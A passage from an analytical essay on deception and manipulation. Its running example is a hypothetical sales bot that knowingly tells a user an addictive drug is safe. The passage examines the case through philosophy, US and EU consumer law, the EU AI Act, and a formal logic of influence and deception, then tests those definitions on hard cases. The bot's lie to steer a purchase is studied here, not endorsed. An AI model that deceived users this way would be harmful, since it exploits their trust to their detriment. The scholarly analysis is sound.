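No entry in the column on bypassing reason is "yes," so bypassing the target's reason is not what distinguishes false information from legitimate persuasion.

### Exaggeration and selective evidence

Suppose the website calls its drug the best thing to happen to backs since the invention of the chair. The claim is false, or at least unverified, but no visitor will believe it. Cohen describes a couple on a bad date who keep an abstract discussion going to avoid silence. They trade careless arguments, and each goes home with a few badly supported beliefs. Neither has manipulated the other, because both understood that they weren't aiming for accuracy. Sales talk is much the same, as long as the customer recognises it as sales talk.

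The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that exaggerating the advantages of an option probably works best on someone who wrongly thinks he is getting objective advice. The website in John's story gives medical advice and sells drugs on the same pages. "An excellent remedy" means little from a man at a market stall, but a patient may reasonably take it as a medical judgment from a site that also answers questions about slipped discs. In either setting, the claim about dependency is a definite statement about what the drug does rather than an exaggeration, and the customer has no reason to discount it.

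Sellers can also mislead by leaving things out. Breakey's 2025 paper concerns a mild form of this that he calls *rational manipulation*. For example, Anna wants to persuade Bob of her view on abortion, which she sincerely thinks is true and well supported. She deliberately omits some facts about fetal development because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion, and Bob has no compelling reason to expect the omission. She has told him nothing false and is trying to lead him to what she takes to be the truth.

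Suppose the seller behind the website believes, on good evidence, that his drug is not addictive. He also knows of one small study that reported dependency, but he thinks it was badly done. He leaves it out in case it scares people like John away from something that would help them.

Breakey thinks this is usually wrong. A person trying to persuade others normally presents her case as full and frank, since that makes it more convincing, and her audience has not agreed to hear only selected evidence. The risk of error also supports his view. People easily feel that their own reasons for ignoring a study are good, but Anna may be mistaken about abortion, and the seller about his drug, and their listeners could have used the withheld evidence to find this out.

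Breakey limits the charge in two ways. First, nobody has time to say everything, so a persuader may put her best points first and leave out weaker considerations. But she may not leave something out *because* it would count against her, or mention it only in the fine print for that reason. Second, the listener's expectations matter. Jurors, for example, know that lawyers will keep some evidence from them. Breakey takes from B. J. Diggs the idea that salespeople, whose job is to sell, may give only the considerations that favour the product, although they may not lie.

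This explains fairly well why one-sidedness is tolerable in a sale and false information is not. A customer who knows he is hearing one side can look for the other. He can't correct for false statements in the same way unless he stops relying on anything the seller says, and then she can't inform him even when she tells the truth. The same reasoning makes the website harder to excuse than an ordinary shop. John had come for advice, and Breakey says rational manipulation can occur when a persuader thinks her role as an advocate is obvious but her listener has reason to think otherwise.

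### Silence about side effects

A seller who knows that the drug is addictive and doesn't mention it is not a rational manipulator in Breakey's sense, because he does not sincerely believe what he wants John to conclude. Gorin describes a similar case, in which a medical researcher needs terminally ill patients for a drug trial. He tells them that the new drug often has serious side effects but that, in an earlier study, patients who took it lived twice as long as patients on the standard drug. All of this is true, but he doesn't tell them that "twice as long" means two months instead of one. Many patients would prefer one fairly comfortable month to two miserable ones.

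The researcher relies on his patients' reasoning just as the bot relies on John's. He has told them nothing false, so the premise about false information needs to be slightly broader to cover him. It should concern any picture of the facts that the persuader knows is wrong in a way that matters to the choice, whether he creates it by making false statements or by leaving facts out. This also fits the meaning of legitimate persuasion used here, because the researcher cannot think that his statements, though each is sound, together make a sound case for joining the trial.

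### A truthful seller with a bad motive

If the drug is harmless and the best thing for John's back, but the website says so only because the drug earns the highest commission, this is manipulation under Gorin's second condition. Gorin supports the condition with the case of Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James used only good arguments, but it is hard to deny that he manipulated Jacques. Klenk gives a milder example of a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about the environment.

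Cohen points out that if people always act from self-interest, as some thinkers have believed, then all advice has an ulterior motive and would count as manipulation under Gorin's definition. Even if they don't, most sellers want to be paid, so their advice would still count. He imagines a man who hopes that a woman will bring her friend to a party. His hope seems irrelevant if she asks him whether she should go and he truthfully says that she would make useful contacts there. But it seems relevant if he seeks her out to say the same thing, knowing that she is in love with him. Gorin's definition doesn't explain the difference.

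In this variant, John has no reason to complain about this purchase, because he got true information that he could assess and based his choice on the facts about the drug. But he has no assurance about the next purchase, since a seller who cares only about commission will make different claims when those pay better. A bad motive is therefore a reason to check a seller's claims, but it does not make true claims deceptive. James's case is different because of what he was trying to bring about. A person can condemn him for wanting his cousin dead without faulting the arguments he gave his cousin.

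Truthful advice can be part of a deception when it is given to make a later lie believable. Gorin imagines somebody who plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months and spends the time until then giving good advice and making true, easily checked statements. A website could do the same by recommending a dozen good products before a bad one.

### A lie told for the target's good

In the original story, Ann took away the pills. Suppose instead that she falsely tells John the manufacturer has recalled them because of contamination. He believes her and throws them out. She has given him what he wanted, a life without addiction, by making him believe something she knows is false.

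On the argument from the target's own choice, Ann has made John's decision for him, just as the bot did, because he throws the pills out in response to a contamination that does not exist. Renzo accepts this consequence for well-meant manipulation in general, holding that manipulating someone towards his own goal still fails to treat him as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Others may find this too severe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle position on which there is something wrong with such an act, but its benefits can outweigh that wrong. On that view, it would still have been better for Ann to find an honest way if there was one.

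Ann very probably could have persuaded John honestly. Gorin gives an example in which honest persuasion might not be possible. Mildred, who has dementia and an infection, refuses to go to hospital whatever reasons her son gives her. She sometimes mistakes him for her dead husband, whom she would obey, so he waits until she makes that mistake, plays the part and tells her to go. Gorin suggests that such means may be permissible when someone is unable to respond to reasons. John can respond to reasons, but he is relying on a false premise, and Ann knows the true one. Her lie would be easier to defend if she had told him the truth first and he had refused to believe her.

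### The legal tests

Consumer law deals with the same kinds of cases, but regulators judge messages that thousands of people may see, and they mostly don't apply the conditions that philosophers place on the deceiver's state of mind.

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement of October 1983, a seller's practice is deceptive if it contains a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. When a seller addresses a particular group, the Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. The statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. The Commission presumes that express claims and claims about health and safety are material. It does not have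 to prove that the seller knew a claim was false, and it generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

The standard also includes "detriment", but under the 1983 statement it is enough that consumers would have chosen differently without the deception. A seller who lied to steer John towards a better drug could therefore not easily defend the lie by pointing to the drug's quality. This reasoning is close to the argument from the target's own choice.

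In the European Union, Article 6 of the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a practice as misleading if it contains false information, or if it otherwise deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer, even with factually correct information. The practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the consumer to take a "transactional decision" that he would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that even deciding to enter a shop can be such a decision. Article 7 covers omissions, and Article 5 allows the common practice of making exaggerated statements that are not meant literally. The subjects listed in Article 6 include a product's risks and, under a 2024 amending directive that member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026, its environmental and social characteristics. The amendment left the basic test unchanged.

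John's website and the website whose false claim nobody has yet believed would both fail both tests. The honest salesman's website would fail them too, although the traditional definition of deception does not count it as deceptive.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is narrower. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing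 their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, meaning influence that is transparent about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and helps people make up their own minds.

If the bot in John's story is an AI system under the Act, rather than a simple script that sends everyone the same text, the ban could well apply to it, since addiction is a significant harm. The ban would probably not apply to a bot that lied to sell an overpriced but harmless cushion, though the directive would still cover that bot.

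Philosophers and regulators mostly differ in what they judge. For philosophers, "deceive" is a success verb, so whether the bot deceived John depends on what John came to believe. Regulators judge the message itself, which can be misleading before anyone has believed it. They need to do this because their main task is to get a message taken down before more people read it. If they had to prove that it had deceived people, they would need to wait for victims, find them, and establish what each believed and would otherwise have bought. A seller could also escape by pointing to visitors who knew better.

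A seller can be ordered to stop making a claim if it is likely to mislead, and such an order does relatively little harm to an honest seller. Courts usually require more before they make one person compensate another. In an American lawsuit for fraud, John would normally have to show that the seller knew the claim was false or was reckless about it, that he himself justifiably relied on it, and that he suffered a loss as a result. These requirements are much closer to Bonnet and colleagues' verbal description of deception, which involves a false claim, a belief and a changed choice.

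## A logical model of influence through changed beliefs

To decide whether John relied on the bot's claim, a court has to ask what he would have done without it. Bonnet and colleagues build this comparison into a formal logic. Their model covers different ways events might go, including some in which the bot never writes to John, and represents what each agent knows, believes and wants. They use it to define influence, persuasion and deception, and then prove from a few assumptions that the bot influences and deceives John.

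### Histories and their value

The model is a collection of *worlds*. Each world specifies which basic facts hold now and what everyone will do from now on. The four basic facts in John's story are whether he has the drug, whether he has ingested it, whether he is addicted, and whether he is in pain. The possible actions are suggesting the drug, taking it, hiding it, and doing nothing (*skip*). At each time step, every agent performs one action. At the first step, for example, the bot suggests the drug while John and Ann skip. A *history* is an endless sequence of such steps.

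Different histories can branch off from the same present, since the bot may write or stay silent, and John may then take the drug or not take it. This shared present is called a *moment*. For any statement φ, `□φ` means that φ is true in every history passing through the moment, so φ is inevitable. `◇φ` means that φ is true in at least one of these histories, and `Xφ` means that φ will be true at the next step.

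Fixed rules connect actions to facts. If John takes the drug while he has it, he ingests it, and once Ann has hidden it, he no longer has it. The bot's suggestion changes none of the basic facts, so it can only make a difference by changing someone's beliefs.

Every history has a value for each agent. For simplicity, Bonnet and colleagues give each agent one thing to want and one thing to avoid. A history is good (+1) for an agent who gets what they want and avoids what they don't, bad (−1) for an agent who does neither, and neutral (0) otherwise. John wants to be free of pain and to avoid addiction. If he never takes the drug, his back keeps hurting but he doesn't become addicted, so that history is neutral for him. By the same rule, a history in which he is addicted but free of pain should also be neutral. However, one assumption about John is that addiction is always bad for him, and the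 examples below follow that assumption.

### Knowledge and belief

Agents usually can't tell which world they are in. For each agent, the model specifies the worlds that the agent cannot rule out. Agent i *knows* φ, written `K_i φ`, if φ is true in all of these worlds. The actual world is always one of them, so an agent cannot know something false.

The model also divides these worlds into plausible and implausible ones. Agent i *believes* φ, written `B_i φ`, if φ is true in every world that i finds plausible. A belief can be false because i may find the actual world implausible. After reading the message, John still can't rule out that the drug is addictive, but he no longer finds it plausible. Plausibility has no degrees here, so John can't think of addiction as unlikely but worth worrying about. Each agent finds at least one world plausible, so no one can believe a contradiction. The model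 therefore excludes the credulous hearer in van Ditmarsch's talk, who accepts the bot's claim without giving up his earlier belief.

When something happens, all agents discard the worlds in which something else would have happened. If the bot makes its suggestion, John discards every world in which it stayed silent, and he then believes whatever is true in all the plausible worlds that are left. If he had been certain that the bot would stay silent, no plausible worlds would be left. All the remaining worlds then become plausible, and John believes only what he knows.

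An agent who is still deciding can't know what he will do. If John is able to take the drug, he must not rule out that he will. `K_i` therefore stands for what an agent knows independently of his own choice. In this sense, the bot knows that John will believe the drug is safe if it writes to him, but it doesn't know that he is about to believe this, because that depends on whether it writes. Bonnet and colleagues use a second symbol, `Kpost_i φ`, for what an agent knows given the action he has chosen.

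### Seeing to it that something happens

The model is a variant of STIT logic, a formal logic of agency built on the phrase "the agent sees to it that". In the simplest version, named after the philosopher Brian Chellas, agent i sees to it that φ, written `[i cstit]φ`, if her action guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. This condition is too easy to satisfy. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever John does, so each of his actions guarantees it, and he would count as seeing to it that the sun rises.

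The *deliberative* version, `[i dstit]φ`, avoids this by also requiring that φ was not inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* calls the guarantee the positive condition and this requirement the negative condition, which holds when φ fails in at least one history through the present moment. Since the agent's actual choice guarantees φ, she must make a different choice in that history. Despite the name, she need not have deliberated.

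Lorini and Sartor prove that one agent cannot see to it that another deliberatively sees to it that φ, which rules out a natural definition of influence. Suppose the bot's message guaranteed that John would deliberatively see to it that he takes the drug. Then, when John chose, he would take the drug in every history still open to him. But he can only do so deliberatively if he doesn't take it in at least one of those histories, which is a contradiction.

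Bonnet and colleagues solve this by having the influencer guarantee a conditional. The bot sees to it that *if John chooses rationally*, he will see to it that he takes the drug. John can still skip the drug, but that would be irrational. They write `[j rstit]φ` for "if j is rational, j sees to it that φ".

In their logic, Lorini and Sartor specify directly which choices are rational, and they left the connection with preferences over outcomes for later work. Bonnet and colleagues make this connection by deriving an agent's rational choices from what he finds plausible and how good the outcomes are for him. A change in John's beliefs can therefore change what it is rational for him to do.

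The model includes two rules for rational choice. An *optimist* chooses an action with the best best-case outcome among those he finds plausible. A *pessimist* chooses an action whose worst plausible outcome is the least bad. Both rules are extreme. An optimist will take the drug for the chance of a cure even if he finds addiction just as plausible, and a pessimist will refuse it if addiction is plausible at all and skipping the drug has no bad outcome.

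### Influence, persuasion and deception in symbols

The definition of influence combines these pieces:

`Influences(i, j, φ) = Kpost_i [i dstit] X [j rstit] φ`

In words, given what i is doing, i knows that it deliberatively sees to it that, at the next step, j will see to it that φ if j is rational. One version covers optimistic targets and another covers pessimistic ones. For the bot, `Kpost_i` means that it knows what its message will do, and `[i dstit]` means that the message guarantees this result, which was not inevitable.

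Persuasion has the same beginning but ends with a belief instead of a choice:

`Persuades(i, j, φ) = Kpost_i [i dstit] X B_j φ`

Here i knowingly sees to it that j will believe φ at the next step, when j might not have believed it.

Deception adds a condition about what the persuader believes:

`Deceives(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i X ¬φ`

The sign `∧` means "and", and `¬` means "not", so the added condition is that i believes φ will be false at the next step. Bonnet and colleagues give the example of a student who tells his professor that family commitments kept him from studying, when he had none.

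This formula has no term for the deceiver's words, so any action will do as long as the deceiver knows it will produce the belief. The formula also doesn't require secrecy, whereas Leturc and Bonnet's definition of manipulation requires the manipulator to conceal from the victim that he is using him.

### From persuasion to influence

Proposition 3 connects persuasion with influence. It concerns a target j who can do some action a, and it has two premises:

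- i persuades j that a could plausibly turn out well for j and that no other action will turn out well
- i knows that at the next step j will be a rational optimist and will be able to do a

The conclusion is that i influences j to do a. In symbols, with `choose(a_j)` for "j does a", `good_j` for "this history is good for j", and `Ratopt_j` for "j chooses as a rational optimist":

`Persuades(i, j, P) ∧ K_i X(Ratopt_j ∧ ◇choose(a_j)) → Influences_opt(i, j, choose(a_j))`

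P stands for what i persuades j of, which is `¬B_j¬(choose(a_j) ∧ good_j)` and, for every other action b, `choose(b_j) → ¬good_j`. The first part means that j finds it plausible that he will do a and be well off, in the sense that he doesn't believe this is false.

The proof is short. After the persuasion, the best plausible outcome of a is +1, while no other action has a plausible outcome better than 0. An optimist chooses the action with the best plausible outcome, so a is his only rational choice. The persuader knew in advance that the persuasion would succeed and that the target would be an optimist, so he also knew that this choice would follow. (Strictly, the proof also needs the target not to have been bound to choose a anyway.)

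The persuader only has to convince an optimist that the action might turn out well. According to Bonnet and colleagues, it is enough to persuade a pessimist that one action has no bad outcome and that all the others do. A website could use this on a pessimistic John by telling him that untreated back pain leads to something worse.

### Kinds of deception

Bonnet and colleagues also distinguish persuaders by how much they know about the claim and by what they expect it to do to the target. A *smooth-talker* persuades someone of φ while knowing neither that φ will be false nor that it won't be:

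`Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ ¬Kpost_i X¬φ ∧ ¬Kpost_i ¬X¬φ`

Their example is a journalist who spreads the story that Barack Obama was a Muslim while having no idea whether it is true. They say this is equivalent to what other logicians have called bullshitting. The formula refers only to knowledge, so it also applies to someone who believes his claim is false without knowing it.

There are three subtypes of deception proper, depending on what the deceiver thinks the false belief will do to the target:

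- Malevolent: `Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i X(B_j φ → bad_j)`
- Benevolent: `Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ B_i X(B_j φ → good_j)`
- Reckless: `Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ ¬Kpost_i X(B_j φ → good_j) ∧ ¬Kpost_i X(B_j φ → bad_j)`

A malevolent deceiver thinks that believing φ will harm the target. Bonnet and colleagues give the examples of a charlatan with a miracle cure for baldness and a website that assures gamblers they are certain to win. A benevolent deceiver expects the belief to do the target good, like an atheist philosopher who persuades credulous citizens that moral behaviour will get them into heaven. Ann's lie about the contaminated pills would also be benevolent. A reckless deceiver knows neither that the belief will be good for the target nor that it will be bad. Bonnet and colleagues' example is Boris Johnson's claim that Brexit would provide money for the National Health Service. They say he neither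 knew nor cared whether Brexit would be good for Britain.

"Malevolent" is a strong word for the first formula, since a deceiver who foresees the harm satisfies the formula even if he regrets the harm. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) separates more features: whether the speaker believes what he says, whether it is true, whether he aims to protect or to harm, and whether the result is beneficial or detrimental. A seller who foresees harm without aiming at it is malevolent by Bonnet and colleagues' definition, but he does not clearly have what Icard and colleagues call a maleficent motive.

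The actual result plays no part in the three subtypes either. If John, after hearing Ann's lie, bought an even more dangerous drug from another website, her deception would still be benevolent. Icard and colleagues show how much can depend on this with a simplified version of Ibbieta's interrogation in which he lies twice. He first names Madrid, which protects Gris, and then the cemetery, which leads to his capture. If one judges the lies by the results that Ibbieta expected, both are permissible. If one judges them by their actual results, only the first is. (Both verdicts assume that he had no better option, such as keeping silent.)

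### How the message works

The formal bot does not tell John that the drug is safe. It performs an action called "suggest", and the model contains no record of what the suggestion says. Its effect comes from what John believes beforehand. One of the assumptions reads:

`K_Bot □ B_John(choose(suggest_Bot) → X(choose(take_John) → ¬addicted_John))`

The assumption is that the bot knows that, whatever anyone does now, John believes that if the bot suggests the drug, then at the next step he will not be addicted if he takes it. A similar assumption covers his belief that only the drug will relieve his pain.

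Before the bot does anything, John therefore believes that the drug is safe if the bot makes its suggestion. The drug may be addictive in some of the worlds he finds plausible, but the bot stays silent in all of those. When the bot makes its suggestion, he discards them, and the drug is safe in every plausible world that remains. Bonnet and colleagues prove the general theorem that if one agent believes a second agent's action will have a certain consequence, and knows that the second is performing the action, then the second agent sees to it that the first believes the consequence will occur.

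In this model, trust is a belief that is conditional on a message and held before the message arrives. *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources* (Amgoud and Demolombe, 2014) gives a similar definition, in which trusting a source's *validity* about a statement means believing that if the source tells you the statement, it is true. If John trusts the bot in this way and notices that it has told him the drug is safe, he can infer that the drug is safe.

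Amgoud and Demolombe also show that this trust follows from two simpler kinds. Trust in the source's sincerity is the belief that if the source tells you something, the source believes it. Trust in its competence is the belief that if the source believes something, it is true. This distinction separates the bot from the honest salesman who is wrong about the drug. John's trust in the validity of both is misplaced, but he is mistaken about the bot's sincerity and the salesman's competence.

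Trust in validity doesn't always depend on trust in sincerity and competence. A patient may accept a diagnosis from a doctor he considers neither sincere nor competent because he thinks the doctor is only passing on a good assistant's findings. John might similarly believe that the bot just forwards what a pharmacist has written. Trust can also be limited to particular statements. A patient who trusts his doctor's competence about cancer may still not believe her when she says he doesn't have it, because he suspects she wants to spare him. John could likewise believe what the website says about pain relief but doubt what it says about dependency.

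Silence can also influence people by changing their beliefs. Amgoud and Demolombe describe a guard whose job is to tell the residents of a building when the elevator fails. Residents who trust him to report every failure conclude from his silence that the elevator is working. Bonnet and colleagues count doing nothing as an action in their model, so their theorem also covers a website with no warning about dependency.

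Trusting a source is separate from knowing what it says. Jiang and Naumov's *In Data We Trust* illustrates this with two newspapers that make opposite predictions about whether a regulator will approve a new drug. Someone who trusts the first paper but hasn't read it believes only that if it predicts approval, the drug will be approved. Once they read that it does, they come to believe that the drug will be approved. A reader who doesn't trust the paper knows what it predicts but draws no conclusion about the drug.

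Jiang and Naumov add an investor who reads both papers and trusts only the first. She knows that many other investors trust the second and expect the regulator to reject the drug, so she concludes that the manufacturer's shares are too cheap. The second paper is useful to her even though she doesn't trust it, because she can infer from it what other investors believe. Similarly, the bot needs to know that John trusts the website, but it doesn't need to trust the website itself.

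Bonnet and colleagues assume that the bot has this knowledge and also knows what John wants and how he makes decisions. A real program would have to find these things out. *Logic-based cognitive planning for conversational agents* (Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that talks to a person and tries to motivate her to take up a sport. To be persuasive, it needs a model of her beliefs and desires, which it builds during the conversation by revising its beliefs about her.

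### Which claim changes John's choice

The bot's message makes two claims, one about safety and one about pain relief. A small example shows what the safety claim does by itself. Suppose that John already thinks that the drug may cure him, and that before the message he finds three courses of events plausible:

| Course of events | Value for John | Plausible before the message | Plausible after the message |
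|---|---|---|---|
| He takes the drug and is cured without becoming addicted | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| He takes the drug and becomes addicted | −1 | Yes | No |
| He skips it | 0 | Yes | Yes |

If John is a pessimist, he refuses the drug before the message, because the worst plausible result of taking it is −1 and the worst result of skipping it is 0. The message removes the row with addiction. The worst plausible result of taking the drug is now +1, so he takes it. (If relief with addiction had the value 0, he would have been undecided before the message, and the message would still have settled the matter.)

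If John is an optimist, the bot's safety claim changes his belief but not his decision. The best plausible result of taking the drug was already +1, so he would have taken it anyway.

Bonnet and colleagues assume that John is an optimist, so the promise of relief must be what changes his choice. Suppose instead that, without the bot's message, John would have thought the drug useless for his back and possibly addictive. The next table shows what each type would do after learning different things from a source he trusts. Skipping the drug always has value 0, and "either" means both choices are rational.

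| What John learns | Plausible values of taking the drug | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 or −1 | Either | Skips |
| It is safe | 0 | Either | Either |
| It relieves pain | +1 or −1 | Takes | Skips |
| It is safe and relieves pain | +1 | Takes | Takes |
| It relieves pain and always causes addiction | −1 | Skips | Skips |

The pessimist is certain to take the drug only if he believes both claims, while the optimist needs to believe only that it relieves pain. If it does relieve pain, the bot could have persuaded an optimistic John to take it by truthfully saying so, without mentioning dependency. The false claim would then have played no part in changing his choice.

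But the bot knows that the drug *does* cause addiction, and the last row shows what John would have done if it had told him so. The answer to the court's question about what John would have done without the false claim therefore depends on what a seller would have told him instead. If John is an optimist, the false claim makes no difference compared with mentioning only the relief, but it determines what he does compared with telling him everything the bot knows.

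The formal model's result depends on which alternatives the modeller gives the bot. The only alternatives in John's story are taking, hiding and skipping, and none of them warns him. If the modeller added an action that let the bot convince John that the drug is addictive, there would be a history in which a rational John skips it. The negative condition for influence would then hold even for an optimist who would have taken the drug if the bot had stayed silent.

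### What the bot and Ann do to John

Bonnet and colleagues carry out their proofs in Epistemic Volitional Action Logic (EVAL). They state that it is sound and complete, meaning that the formulas provable from its rules are exactly those true in every model of this kind. They also conjecture that a computer can check whether a formula could be true using memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length. If so, a program could in principle determine whether a described exchange counts as deception, though perhaps only for small examples.

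Proposition 4 covers both halves of John's story. From eight assumptions about what the agents know, it follows that

`Influences_opt(Bot, John, X ingested) ∧ X Influences_opt(Ann, John, X ¬ingested)`

In words, the bot influences John to ingest the drug, and at the next step Ann influences him not to.

In the proof for the bot, John notices the suggestion and, given his conditional beliefs, then thinks taking the drug is the only action that could turn out well. As in Proposition 3, a rational optimist chooses to take it, and John can ingest it because he has the drug and Ann has not yet hidden it.

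The remaining condition is that the result was not inevitable. Bonnet and colleagues derive this from John's ability to skip the drug, but that ability doesn't show that he might rationally have skipped it if the bot had stayed silent.

Proposition 5 concerns deception. It drops the two assumptions about Ann and adds that the bot knows two further things: ingesting the drug causes addiction, and addiction is bad for John. The conclusion is

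`MalevolentDeception(Bot, John, ingested ∧ ¬addicted)`

The bot persuades John that he will have taken the drug and will not be addicted. This is deception because the bot believes these will not both be true, and it is malevolent because the bot expects the result to be bad for John.

Ann's influence begins one step after the bot's. In this logic, agents who act at the same time cannot take away each other's options, so Ann can't prevent John from taking a pill at the second step while she hides the rest. At the third step the pills are gone, and Bonnet and colleagues assume that John can only skip. An agent's only option counts as rational for both optimists and pessimists, so John "rationally" sees to it that he doesn't ingest the drug, as Ann knew he would.

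Ann's act would not count as influence under Lorini and Sartor's 2014 definition, which requires the target to see to it *deliberatively* that the result comes about. He must therefore still have an alternative after the influencer has acted. Bonnet and colleagues use the simpler Chellas version for the target, so they can count the empty closet as influence. Eating the apple counts as influence under both definitions, because the other person could still choose the pear but takes the banana, which she likes better.

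## Testing the logical definition on hard cases

The formulas give the answers that Bonnet and colleagues wanted for John and Ann, but other websites are harder cases. Comparing the formulas with the phrase "successful influencing by providing false information" reveals seven problems. Bonnet and colleagues mention one, deception by telling the truth, and they plan to add degrees of belief, which would help with another. The other problems, and most of the repairs suggested here, follow from taking the formulas literally and are not in their paper.

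### Claims that turn out to be true

If the bot is mistaken and the drug is harmless, its message is still deception under the formula, because `B_i X ¬φ` concerns only what the bot believes. The phrase "successful influence through false information" does not cover this case, because the bot provided no false information.

Adding `X ¬φ`, the condition that the claim will be false, removes the mismatch. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* gets a similar result by defining a lie as a statement that the speaker *knows* to be untrue. But that definition also excludes a seller who says his drug is safe when he correctly believes it is dangerous but lacks the evidence to know it, so adding the falsity condition is the better fix.

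Bonnet and colleagues might prefer to keep the formula unchanged. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, also require only that a liar believe his statement is false. Van Ditmarsch (2011) does the same in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, though he grants that someone whose lie turns out to be true could say with some justification that he had not really lied.

The repaired formula can still show that the mistaken bot deceives John about its own honesty, because φ can stand for "the bot believes that the drug is safe". Sakama and colleagues have a separate formula for lies that aim at this kind of belief. In an example they borrow from Mahon, a crime boss has identified an undercover agent and tells him that the organisation has no informants. The boss can't expect the agent to believe this, but he can hope the agent will think that the boss believes it.

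The formula also refers to the wrong time in some cases. Suppose a site falsely announces that its drug is the country's best-selling painkiller, knowing that the announcement will bring in enough orders to make the claim true by the next step. The site therefore doesn't believe `X ¬φ`, and the formula does not count the announcement as deception. van Ditmarsch describes a lie that takes longer to become true. Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3, and each knows only their own number and that the two are consecutive. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill falsely replies that he knows hers. If Anne believes him, she concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. Bill then learns from her announcement that she has 2, so his claim to know her number has become true.

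When the site made its announcement, its visitors were wrong about how well the drug was selling. Lorini and Sartor's logic can describe that earlier state with the formula `Yφ`, which means that φ was true at the previous step. If `Yφ` replaces φ in the definition, the best-seller claim counts as deception.

Claims about the seller's own conduct cause a further difficulty. For example, the bot might tell John that it has put a pack aside for him, when it could have done so but wrote to him instead. `B_i` stands for what the bot believes before taking its own choice into account, so if the bot considered both actions plausible, it did not believe in this sense that there would be no pack. The formula for deception therefore needs a belief operator to match `Kpost`.

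### Belief without choice, and choice for another reason

`Deceives` requires only belief success, while the phrase also requires choice success. The obvious translation is therefore `Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ Influences(i, j, ψ)`, where φ is the false claim and ψ is the purchase.

This still leaves out the word "by". Suppose a site writes that a Swiss doctor founded it, which is false, and in the same message offers half off the price. A visitor believes the story about the doctor but buys because of the discount. Both halves of the translation are true of him, although the false belief had nothing to do with his purchase. One could add this condition:

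`□(X ¬B_j φ → X ◇¬[j rstit] ψ)`

The test requires that, in every history where the visitor does not come to believe φ, he has a rational choice that doesn't lead to the purchase. The Swiss doctor fails this test if the site could have offered the discount alone, since the visitor's only rational choice would still have been to buy. But the test also lets a site escape the definition by having a second lie ready that would have worked equally well. Any test based on what would have happened without the cause has trouble with such backups.

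Sakama and colleagues connect the lie to its purpose differently, through what they call a lie with an objective. For example, a salesperson wants a customer to buy a product and believes he will if its quality is high, so she tells him it is high even though she believes it is low. In this account, the speaker doesn't have to care whether the hearer believes the claim itself. A woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove may only want him to believe that she can't talk.

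Their formula includes the link that the simple translation lacks, but their logic has operators only for belief, intention and communication, so "buy" appears in the formula as something the customer *believes* rather than something he does. The 2021 logic adds operators for action and rational choice.

Bonnet and colleagues' phrase is arguably closer to a definition of fraud than of deception. According to Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, M. Simmons defined fraud as a lie that the victim believes and acts on, losing money or property as a result. The phrase includes every part of this definition except the loss.

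### A site that fools three visitors in a hundred

A false claim can benefit the person who makes it even if few readers believe it. Suppose a hundred people read on a website that a drug is not addictive, and three of them believe it, but the site's operator couldn't have known in advance which three. `Persuades` requires the persuader to know that its action will produce the belief in a particular target. The operator doesn't know this about any reader, so under the formula the operator has persuaded and deceived no one, which is an awkward result for a theory meant for automated persuaders.

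Bonnet and colleagues say that their definition covers only successful deception. That explains why the other ninety-seven visitors don't count as deceived. The site did deceive these three, though its operator didn't know in advance that it would.

Replacing knowledge with belief isn't enough. Heidenreich discusses a definition by Georg Meggle in which the deceiver only has to *believe* that his message will convince the hearer, and the message must then convince him. This would cover a confident seller who turns out to be right. But it wouldn't cover someone running a site that convinces three visitors in a hundred, because he expects each individual visitor not to believe it.

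The definition would still be too demanding if we removed `Kpost_i` and kept the rest, because the site would then deceive a visitor only if its message in fact guaranteed his belief. If a friend might have phoned one of the three visitors at that moment with a warning, the message did not guarantee that visitor's belief, even though no friend phoned and he believed it.

The approach of Sakama and colleagues gives a more natural answer. They define deception by lying as

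`LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ`

where `⇒` means that the second thing is a consequence of the first. The lie has to cause the belief, and the liar has to intend it, but he doesn't have to know that he will succeed. The site lies to all hundred visitors, deceives three, and attempts to deceive the rest. Firozabadi and colleagues went further in 1998 and counted the attempt itself as deception, using an operator for trying to bring something about. Heidenreich rejects that as a definition because deceiving requires success.

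A site can also be nearly certain about a crowd while knowing little about any one member. If each of 1,000 visitors independently has a three percent chance of believing the claim, the chance that nobody does is less than one in a trillion. The formula could allow for this by replacing `B_j φ` with "at least one visitor believes φ". The site still wouldn't *know* that it will fool somebody, since it can't rule out that nobody will believe the claim. With the graded beliefs that Bonnet and colleagues have in mind, near certainty could be enough.

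### Foreseen misunderstandings

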